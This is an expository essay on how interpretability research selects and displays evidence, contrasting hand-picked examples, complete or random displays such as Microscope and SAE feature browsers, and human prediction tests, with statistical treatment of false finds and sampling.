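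Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps, the attribution maps that show which pixels an output depends on. Some of these maps look highly structured, with crisp outlines of a bird or a dog, but the photograph already contained those outlines. A map's complexity doesn't show whether its structure came from the network or the image. They conclude that such a map needs support from some other argument or experiment. Researchers have run one kind of experiment, randomising a network's weights to see whether the maps change.

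A real pattern can also have a false explanation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recall in *Zoom In* that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still hold versions of the first two, that organisms are made of cells and that each cell is also a distinct entity. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Schwann could not have learned this from a picture like Hooke's, which shows that cells exist but hardly anything about how they form.

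### Ten curve detectors

The same group, then at OpenAI, made the most thorough study of a few chosen units. In an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, they found ten neurons that each seemed to respond to curved lines of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They expected to study these neurons for a week but spent months, and published the details in a long Distill article in 2020.

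The researchers had reasons beyond appearance for choosing curve detectors. Almost everyone accepts that image networks contain edge detectors, but many people doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces, so curves were a useful middle case. Curves are also easy to draw to specification, and the neurons are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. Both properties made it easier for the researchers to find out if they were wrong.

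In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. The last column below gives a mistake that each one helps to exclude.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Mistake it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The optimised images contained curves every time, even with a term that rewarded variety | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
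| Photographs | The strongest activations came from curves at the expected orientation, moderate ones from flatter or tilted curves | The synthetic image resembles nothing the neuron meets in practice |
| Drawn shapes | Plain drawn curves excited the neuron strongly near one orientation, lines and sharp corners did not | Colour, texture or a familiar object is the real cause |
| Rotation | As a photograph turned, one neuron fell silent and the next one in the family started to fire | The ten neurons only happen to look alike |
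| Incoming weights | The connections from earlier line and curve detectors amount to a procedure for detecting curves | The match with curves has no mechanism behind it |
| Outgoing weights | Later detectors for circles and spirals draw on these neurons | The network computes the quantity and ignores it |
| Weights set by hand | The researchers wrote the weights themselves and got similar behaviour | The explanation is too vague to work |

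As the third row shows, a drawn arc with no clock in it could excite one of these neurons up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Many of the photographs that excite this neuron most are of clocks, so a reader who saw only the top examples might have wrongly labelled it a clock detector. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to reconstruct the whole curve-detecting procedure from the weights as an artificial network that people can read.

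The researchers chose the neurons but not all the photographs. For one neuron, they drew a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, including the bands where the neuron did not activate. One researcher then sorted more than 800 of these images, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The neuron's activation separated the four groups well.

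The results were less tidy for weak activations. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves fall where the neuron barely fires or doesn't fire at all. To judge how much this matters, the researchers weighted each level of activation a by its frequency p(a), which gives its contribution to the average activation:

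$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da$$

Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of this total. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images. Attribution maps did reveal faint curves in many photographs where the labeller had missed them. After labelling hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust what he saw. The researchers' explanation may well be right, but it uses the neuron to correct labels that were meant to test it.

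Olah and colleagues write that some other kind of image might still excite these neurons, but it would have to be rare or excite them only weakly. This modest, well-supported conclusion about ten neurons took several people months to reach.

### Circuits in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), describes the technique. The researchers train a "replacement model" that uses sparse features, 30 million in this case, to imitate the original's layers of neurons. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. They prune the graph to its more important parts and group related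 features by hand.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, found using a separate prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut.

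In another case, a model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it produced a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

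Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about selection. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes and therefore a biased sample. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model lacks the relevant features. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention, but they did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. They also warn that some interventions could hardly have failed, because the way they hold earlier layers fixed guarantees certain effects, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the answer changing to Sacramento.

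The figure of a quarter is helpful, but it doesn't describe prompts in general. The researchers chose the prompts, presumably with some idea of what would be interesting, and judged for themselves what counted as insight. Someone who applied the method to text picked at random from the model's ordinary use might succeed much less often.

### The arithmetic of a search

The effect of a search on the evidence depends mostly on how easily a meaningless unit can pass for a meaningful one. Suppose that the display of a meaningless unit looks coherent to an inspector with probability p, and that the inspector goes through n such units. If the units are independent of one another, then

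$$\text{expected false finds} = np, \qquad \Pr(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 1% and n at 1,000, the inspector will find about ten coherent-looking units that mean nothing, and the chance of finding at least one is 99.996%. A paper that presented the best of them would give no evidence that the units mean anything. If p is one in a billion, the same search has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false find, and a coherent-looking unit is as convincing as it would be if the inspector had looked at it first. In a search through the 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the chance of a false find rises to about 3%.

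When p is only moderately small, a researcher can report how many of the units examined look coherent. If p is 1% and 200 of 1,000 units look coherent, chance accounts for only about ten of them, but a total of twelve would be hard to distinguish from noise. The researcher can also run a new test on the units already chosen. If meaningless units pass a second, independent test 1% of the time, on average only 0.1 of the ten false finds will survive it, and 0.001 will survive a third such test. This is why the evidence for curve detectors is much stronger than any one of its pictures, though its seven parts are not fully independent because several rely on the same activations.

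It is much harder to say who should estimate p, and how. Olah and Jermyn give no procedure and rely on patterns that are "orders of magnitude past the bar". One could mix displays from a network with random weights with real ones, show them to an inspector, and count how often the random ones look coherent. But if none of 300 random displays looks coherent, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1%. Showing that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion random displays, none of which looked coherent, so an estimate that small has to come from a model of chance or from somebody's judgement.

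It is easy to underestimate how likely a pattern is to arise by chance. In InceptionV1, the weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one form a 5 × 5 grid, and the large positive weights lie along the curve. If the five largest weights were equally likely to fall anywhere in such a grid, the chance of their falling on five positions named in advance would be 1 in 53,130, or 1 in 2.8 billion for two separate grids. But if someone inspecting the weights would have accepted any of a thousand arrangements as meaningful, the chance rises to about 2% for one grid and about 1 in 2,800 for two. Neighbouring weights in a trained network also tend to be similar, which makes smooth shapes more common than they would be under random placement. These problems are less serious for the curve detectors because the later neuron's preferred curve predicts where the large weights should lie, so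 the researchers had little freedom to choose the pattern afterwards.

These figures also leave out the possibility that the method itself creates the pattern. Saliency maps are the obvious example. If there is a 1% chance that a method routinely creates the pattern, the overall chance of seeing it in a meaningless unit is about 1%, however intricate it is. Hooke's readers could look at cork through another microscope, but readers of an interpretability paper often have only one method.

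The argument from complexity therefore applies to fewer displays than its examples suggest. A wall of cells or a grid of weights in the shape of a curve may well be too complex to arise by chance. But chance could usually produce a list of ten text excerpts that seem to share a theme, and much of the literature on SAE features consists of such lists.

### Existence and prevalence

Even sound examples don't show how common a mechanism is, as Lindsey and colleagues accept when they call their cases existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "the typical case" is a neuron, or some other direction, that people can understand. They base this on thousands of hours of looking at neurons, and it may be true, but their published examples can't establish it. They also describe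 polysemantic neurons, which don't fit this claim, as a major obstacle.

The same gap exists within a single behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a causal pathway researchers identify may be only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour, in which case it is hard to tell whether that pathway would be enough alone. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is one case that the researchers happened to notice.

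Defenders can reply that people often dispute whether something happens at all. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead and choose each word only when they come to it. A few successes can also show that a method is worth pursuing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, finds the strongest evidence for circuit research in narrow phenomena such as induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

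This reply works less well for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is safe, because the auditor needs to know what the method misses and a collection of successes doesn't show that. Lindsey and colleagues think that their present method would very likely miss safety-relevant computation, and that a failure to find problems should reassure people only slightly.

### Stories that fit the pictures

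The other common objection is that people readily find meaning even where there is none. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists telling accurate explanations from narratives that humans have imposed as one of the field's main challenges, and adds that cherry-picked results don't demonstrate an understanding of a neuron. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* raises a related objection to Anthropic's SAE work. If some features match human concepts and others do not, researchers need more than a plausible label to identify the ones that do.

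An April Fools' post from 2024 turned the objection into a joke by presenting invented SAE features in displays styled after Anthropic's. One feature fires on strings of DNA and makes no sense at first, so the post shows more and more of the surrounding text, then concludes that the feature detects the DNA of the brown rat, "Japanese variants in particular". Another has four levels of activation, which the post decodes as Morse code. A third marks events that *The Simpsons* predicted. One of its top examples is humanity's first contact with aliens in 2025, and the post responds with a promise to watch the news. The post also reports that GPT-4 confirmed some of the labels.

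Since the features are invented, the post isn't evidence that any researcher has made these mistakes, but the steps it describes are familiar. They are changing the display settings until a pattern appears, explaining away the example that doesn't fit, and checking the label against the same excerpts that suggested it. The Morse code is also a problem for the argument from complexity. A legible message would be very unlikely to appear by chance, but it would reveal nothing about a network, because the people who made the display wrote it. Olah and Jermyn's definition excludes structure from another source, but a reader can't always tell where structure came from, and Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research".

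Honest researchers can also misinterpret what a neuron detects. One neuron in the layer after the curve detectors looked at first like a detector for upward-facing curves, with odd extra responses at two other angles. After looking at more photographs, the researchers decided that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. They offered it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

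One answer is that researchers have sometimes found things they weren't looking for. Olah and colleagues didn't expect to find neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, and the researchers who studied the couplet had expected improvisation. If they were wrong, they at least didn't make the mistake of Worthington, who saw regular splashes because he expected them. But people can also invent explanations for surprising results.

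A better answer is to test the explanation with a prediction that could fail. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. This partly meets the demand of the researchers Leavitt and Morcos that the field make falsifiable claims. The Dallas experiment was a test of this kind. Swapping the "Texas" features for the "California" ones produced Sacramento, which would have been unlikely if the features labelled "Texas" had been unrelated to Texas.

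The test is less good at distinguishing between similar descriptions of a feature. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the experiment would probably have come out the same whether the researchers had labelled it "Texas" or "Texas law". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a description can predict a feature's activations and also fit unrelated features. It therefore asks for tests on contrasting inputs that were not used to write the description, and for evidence that the description fits this feature better than it fits neighbouring ones.

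## The case for showing everything or a random sample

People who want researchers to publish everything, or a random sample, overlap with those who favour the clearest cases. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the defence of cherry-picking, also helped build OpenAI Microscope and activation atlases, two of the most ambitious attempts to show a whole network. His co-author Adam Jermyn did the scoring for one of the field's main studies of randomly chosen features.

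### What a hand-picked display hides

Suppose that a share π of a network's units are interpretable, and that an author publishes each interpretable unit with probability s and each of the others with probability t. The share of published units that are interpretable will then be about

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,t}$$

If 10% of the units are interpretable and the author is fifty times as likely to publish one of those, about 85% of the published units will be interpretable. If half of the units are interpretable, the same preference gives 98%, so the two papers would look much alike. A reader could not work out the true share without knowing the strength of the preference, which the author probably doesn't know either. In a random sample chosen before anyone looked at the units, interpretable and uninterpretable units are equally likely to appear, so the published share matches the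 true share on average. In a complete display, every unit appears and the two shares are equal.

A complete display also lets readers look for things the author didn't think of. For example, an outside reader made the low estimate of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's specificity from a graph that Anthropic had published. Anyone with access to all of Worthington's drawings could have counted the lopsided splashes. A random sample is much less useful for this, because it usually won't contain the particular unit a reader wants to check.

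### Microscope, activation atlases and feature browsers

OpenAI's *Microscope* went online in 2020 with visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine well-known image classifiers (the announcement gives both numbers). OpenAI called these networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in detail. Analytics India Magazine put the collection at millions of images. Every neuron has its own web page, so researchers can link to the neurons they make claims about. In OpenAI's example, a researcher claims that one unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the layer before. A sceptical colleague can open all three pages in seconds. Making the pictures from scratch takes minutes per neuron and can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor for whole networks.

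Microscope shows neurons one at a time, but networks usually use them in combination. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compare neurons to letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than common words do. To find common combinations, they ran one million random photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set, through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. This gave them a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made a feature visualisation of each average. They labelled each cell with the class it most supports, and in some versions scaled the cell by the number of vectors it holds.

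Let v be a cell's average and h the activation vector that a synthetic image produces. The usual target for the optimisation is h · v, which does nothing to stop the image from exciting unrelated neurons as well. Carter and colleagues gave more weight to the angle θ between the two vectors by maximising

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}} = (h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}\theta$$

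where a larger n makes the angle matter more.

The atlases revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In an atlas comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver", Carter and colleagues noticed something round and metallic on the scuba side that the network associated most strongly with steam locomotives. The network seemed to be using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. Another detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". The researchers tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, and the patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. OpenAI, in its own account of the work, says that a patch of noodles made the network mistake a frying pan for a wok 45% of the time, and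 that some other patches succeeded as often as 93% of the time.

The patches confirmed that browsing a broad display can reveal real faults. The results don't show how many faults the network has, because the researchers chose which classes to compare and say that not every comparison produced a working patch. An atlas is also less complete than it looks, because if a cell contains two quite different kinds of activation, the reader sees one picture of their average, which may resemble neither.

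For language models, the closest equivalent is the feature browser. Bricken and colleagues published one that covers every feature in 90 sets of SAE features. It shows text that activates each feature, the next tokens the feature makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when the feature is set to zero. Readers can put the features in random order and repeat the researchers' evaluation. A second view shows every feature active on each token of 25 passages. The passages determine which features appear, so features without an obvious theme appear next to the clear ones. Neuronpedia, a public website, now offers similar pages for SAEs that several groups have trained on open language models.

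### Scoring a random set of features

Bricken and colleagues also tested how interpretable the features were outside the cases they had picked. From the 4,096 features of their main SAE, they first removed 168 that never activated on 100 million examples and 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Jermyn then scored a random set of the remaining 3,636 features, along with randomly chosen neurons, without being told which were which.

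To avoid judging a unit only by its strongest examples, the team divided the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and sampled evenly across them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit from all the intervals and the next tokens the unit made more likely, then scored intervals separately against that interpretation.

| What Jermyn rated | Points |
|---|---|
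| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any of those tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit that gets full marks on the third row has no misfits to score on the fourth. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called this threshold very subjective.

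Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median neuron got 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval got 12. The interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. The team suggested that a learned feature might point in a slightly different direction from the ideal one, and so respond inconsistently when it is only weakly active. Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In one, Claude used a description of each unit to predict which tokens the unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

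A few generous marks can't explain the difference between 0 and 12. The blinding was probably imperfect, though, because an SAE feature is active on far fewer tokens than a typical neuron, and someone who has looked at many of both could often guess which he was seeing. Jermyn, the only rater, was also an author of the paper and had helped write the rubric.

It is harder to say how interpretable the features are in absolute terms. A median of 12 means at least half of the feature intervals scored 12 or more, but it doesn't show how many scored below 8. It also doesn't cover the features that the team had removed. Bricken and colleagues report in an appendix that almost none of the very rarely active features were interpretable. Even if all 3,636 remaining features were interpretable, they would make up only 89% of the SAE's features.

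The equal intervals also affect the result, because weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. Suppose that 90% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest of the eleven intervals and only a quarter of those fit the label, while all the stronger ones fit. Averaging over the intervals gives 93%, although only about a third of all the activations fit. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar complaint about the browser for Claude 3 Sonnet, which also uses evenly spaced intervals rather than deciles (groups with equal numbers of activations). The post suggests printing the share of activations beside each interval, for instance "0.4% of activations". Bricken and colleagues emphasise strong activations because these have larger effects on the model's predictions. Equal intervals are therefore sensible for studying what a feature does, but poor for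 estimating specificity unless the shares appear beside them.

### Replications and a dispute

The comparison with neurons has held up fairly well. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher invited by the team to comment, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. Working in parallel, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used automated scoring on a six-layer model and also found features substantially more interpretable than neurons. Templeton and colleagues later got the same result from random features in a far larger model.

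Nanda's replication also shows how much the result of a random sample depends on which features it is drawn from. None of his features were dead, but more than half activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these rare features detected nearly the same inputs. On one input, 95% of them activated together, and he could not interpret the direction they shared. A random sample of all his features would therefore consist mostly of features that share this unexplained direction, while a sample that excluded them could give a much more favourable result.

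A more serious dispute is over what an interpretable feature is evidence of. Text has its own structure, so an SAE might find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of their model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others and concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia language models of many sizes, using automated measures. They randomised the weights in several ways and found that, in many settings, the usual measures did not distinguish the trained networks from the random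 ones.

Both findings may be right. A feature that activates on every "span" and on nothing else is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activations perfectly. Under Jermyn's rubric it could earn 3 points for confidence, 5 for fit and 3 for specificity, for a total of 11, well above the threshold of 8, even if its effects on the next token made no sense. Bricken and colleagues seem to have judged the shuffled model by browsing its features, and scoring a random set of them with the same rubric would have been a stronger check. They do have separate evidence that the features matter to the real model, because the features' effects on the output usually matched the interpretations even though the SAE's training never used those effects.

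### What sixty features can establish

Suppose that a researcher draws 60 features at random from a stated pool and judges 45 of them interpretable. The observed share p is 75%. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With n = 60, the interval runs from 63% to 84%. It would hardly change if the pool contained 34 million features instead of 4,000, because precision depends almost entirely on the sample size. Sixty features are therefore enough to show that most of an SAE's features are interpretable, at least by that researcher's standard, but too few to distinguish 70% from 80%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many features.

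A clean result can easily be misread. If all 60 features pass, the failure rate f could still be large enough for this to happen by luck 5% of the time:

$$(1-f)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 4.9\%$$

Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE has about 12 million live features, so a failure rate of 4.9% would mean nearly 600,000 bad ones. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether SAEs usually work, but an auditor would want to know what those features respond to.

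Both calculations assume independent observations. Jermyn's 412 scores came from 162 units, and two intervals from the same unit tend to get similar scores because he judged them against one interpretation. If m is the average number of intervals per unit and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With n = 412 and m = 2.5, this falls from 412 when ρ is 0 to about 160 when ρ is 1. The true figure must lie between these two values, and it covers features and neurons together.

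The intervals also account only for sampling error, not the rater's mistakes. If the rater accepts one meaningless feature in five and never rejects a meaningful one, an observed share of 75% corresponds to a true share of about 69%, and a larger sample won't correct the error. The researcher could estimate how often the rater is wrong by mixing in features from a network with random weights, provided there is agreement on whether features like the one for "span" should count as meaningful.

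### Why a ranking can't replace a random draw

The top 50 features on some measure can be unrepresentative of the rest, even though nobody chose them by eye and anyone can check the list. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much worse a language model predicts text when one feature is set to zero. It then trained further SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, and counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

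One would expect the opposite, since a feature on which the model depends should be easier to find again. The explanation starts from a few extremely large values that many language models produce inside their layers. Because of these values, activations can vary overwhelmingly along one direction. Call it v, and let u be any direction at right angles to it. An SAE can represent v with a single feature, or with two features that point slightly to either side:

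$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

When d₁ and d₂ are both active at strength z, their sum is 2z cos θ v. The u parts cancel, so the reconstruction is equally good whatever u is, and each training run may learn a different u. If a researcher sets d₂ to zero, nothing cancels the u part of d₁, and the model receives a signal that was never in its activations. Real SAEs divide the direction among dozens of features, but the effect is the same. In four of the models, removing only the parts at right angles to v reproduced between 88% and 100% of the average damage. A feature can therefore rank as important mainly because it was cancelling parts of other features that the SAE itself introduced.

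The problem appeared in seven of the ten models, but in the two Gemma models 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. It also disappeared in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variation. The problem also depends on the type of SAE. The main experiments used SAEs that keep the 64 strongest features on each token and discard the rest, without penalising large activations. SAEs that penalise the total activation favour the single feature pointing along v, because it needs less activation to have the same effect. In those SAEs, at least 95% of the top 50 features recurred in every model. The SAEs of Bricken and of Templeton have such a penalty, so the result isn't direct evidence against them.

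The study also offers two remedies. Researchers can remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, or leave the features that partly align with it out of the ranking. In the affected models, either remedy raised the share of recurring top features to more than 70%. With the first remedy, the ten most important features recurred 1.4 to 2 times as often as features in general. The repaired ranking is much better for finding important features, but its top features are still not typical, because they now recur unusually often.

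### Too many units, and too few of the rare ones

The usual objection to complete displays, that nobody can look at them, is much stronger for SAEs than for InceptionV1. Molnar, in *Disadvantages*, counts over 5,000 channels in InceptionV1. Showing two synthetic images per channel, one for positive and one for negative activations, plus eight training photographs would require more than 50,000 images. At a minute per channel, one person could view them all in about two working weeks. At the same pace, the live features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would take about a hundred working years. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, accept that people cannot interpret all of an SAE's features by hand and use language models instead.

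But few people need to read all of a complete display. Someone who doubts a claim about one feature can look up that feature, and someone who wants to know how common good features are can check a random sample. The objection does mean that publication can't be treated as inspection, since a feature may have a page in a browser that no one has ever looked at.

Sampling has the opposite weakness of almost certainly missing rare features. If a kind of feature makes up a share q of the pool, a researcher has to draw about 3/q features to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind. If 100 of 12 million live features concerned deception, the sample would need about 360,000 features. The only practical way to find such features is to run the model on relevant text and see which ones activate, but features found this way won't be representative. A researcher can publish both kinds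 of evidence as long as readers can tell which features were found by searching and which were drawn at random.

### Readers who do the choosing

Another objection to showing everything is that it leaves the difficult work of interpretation to the reader. Molnar warns that feature visualisations can create an illusion of understanding, even for someone who has seen thousands of them. Many match no human concept, several units may respond to the same thing, and knowing that one neuron responds to daisies reveals little about how the network works. Readers using a browser also lack some safeguards that Jermyn had, because they usually know what kind of unit they are looking at and they have no rubric or fixed sample.

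Readers can also turn a complete display back into a curated one, for example by browsing a thousand features and posting only the best three. When Carter and colleagues compared fireboats with streetcars, they said that they had cherry-picked the examples from their atlas for brevity, but their readers could explore the rest of the atlas and check. The makers of a feature browser can help by opening it on a random feature and by publishing their own scores for a random set, which readers can compare with their impressions. Experiments that show people both hand-picked and random units can test how accurate those impressions are.

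### Choices made before the sample

The hardest objection to answer is that a complete display is complete only relative to earlier choices. Microscope covers every "significant" layer, so someone decided which layers were significant. An activation atlas shows what a network does with the photographs in its sample. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their atlas had strikingly uniform skin colour, and suspected that the training data was the cause. They drew their sample from the same data, so the atlas alone can't separate what the network can represent from what the photographs happened to contain.

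The layout of an atlas can also change a good deal with the settings of the algorithm that arranges it, and a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages. Carter and colleagues also tried standard clustering methods, which group the activation vectors directly and so ensure that each picture represents activations close to it. They rejected these methods because the pictures looked subjectively worse and were less interpretable. Their judgement of the pictures therefore affected every cell, even though they did not choose individual cells by eye.

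Similarly, Bricken and colleagues judged their SAEs by several signs, including whether the features seemed interpretable when they looked at them. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it means that the random set Jermyn scored came from an SAE whose training recipe had already benefited from that kind of inspection. His scores are good evidence about that SAE, but the same recipe might do less well on a model for which nobody had adjusted it.

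Researchers also choose the training seed. Individual features vary between seeds, but the share that are interpretable could still be stable, and researchers can check this by sampling from several runs. They can also tune the training settings on some models or seeds, fix them, and then draw the published sample from an SAE trained afterwards.

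## The case for testing displays on their readers

Anyone who publishes a display of a unit implies that people who look at it will learn how the unit behaves. Supporters of the third view propose to test this. They judge a display good if people who have seen it can predict what the network does on new inputs, whether an expert picked the display, a formula ranked it or a random draw produced it. A striking image and a complete feature browser can both fail this test, and neither intricate detail nor unbiased sampling makes up for failing it. The test is therefore a check on the other two views as well as an alternative to them.

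A single number can express the result. Suppose readers answer a share A₀ of the questions correctly without the display and a share A_d with it. The display then supplies a fraction

$$g = \frac{A_d - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

of the improvement that was available. If g is 0, the display told readers nothing useful, and if g is 1 they make no mistakes. Both accuracies depend on the questions, which somebody has to choose.

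### Claims that could turn out false

The argument for such tests began as a criticism of how the field worked. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) wrote that researchers relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples, and that this had led to illusory progress. Researchers usually assumed, without checking, that a method showed something real about the network and that the example on the page represented the phenomenon it illustrated. A vivid picture makes both assumptions easy to accept because it makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

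Leavitt and Morcos use an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár to show that an optimised image may look nothing like the inputs a neuron detects. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, almost no points lie near the peak, although in one or two dimensions most lie fairly close to it. If an image consists of d independent, normally distributed pixel values centred on grey with standard deviation σ, its distance from plain grey is close to σ√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so nearly every noise image lies about 388σ from grey. Suppose a neuron detects this noise, and its activation follows the probability density. An optimiser maximising this neuron's activation would return a plain grey square, which resembles none of the noise images the neuron detects.

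Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They illustrate this by gradually strengthening a claim about neurons that respond selectively to one feature.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Some might exist by chance, or without mattering |
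| Average | If the network needs them for its best accuracy, removing them should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and an outcome |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, silencing those should do more damage | Sets two explanations against each other |

Most curated displays support a claim that something exists. Leavitt and Morcos consider proof of existence a weak result unless there was good reason to doubt it. The finding that a language model planned its rhymes arguably meets this exception, since the researchers had expected the model to improvise.

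The field has moved some way towards this standard. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic studies now more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper adds that a claim precise enough for debugging would need a stable unit, interventions with predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

Leavitt and Morcos also criticise researchers who design explanations for people but never run a controlled experiment to check whether people benefit. Most of the experiments available for them to discuss tested attribution maps, which helped readers little or not at all.

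### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on a network's intermediate units. For each question, the participant saw nine images that strongly excite one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that push its activation as low as possible. The participant also saw two new photographs from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set, one from each end of the channel's activation range on that set. They then chose the photograph that excites the channel, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and learned the answer.

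In the first experiment, ten people familiar with this type of network answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 82% (±4 points) of the time with synthetic images (feature visualisations) and 92% (±2 points) with natural photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. So g was about 64% for the synthetic images and 84% for the photographs. When participants were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and reported the highest confidence much more often.

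The result surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the questions also use photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is a good reply for that purpose, though anyone studying how a unit responds to unusual images would need different questions.

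In a second experiment, 23 people answered questions about 80 channels, 60 of them new, with varying numbers of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With the full display from the first experiment, they scored 91% and 72%. The score for photographs was similar to that in the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. Most of the channels were different, and probably the people too, but readers who remember only the 82% will overestimate the method.

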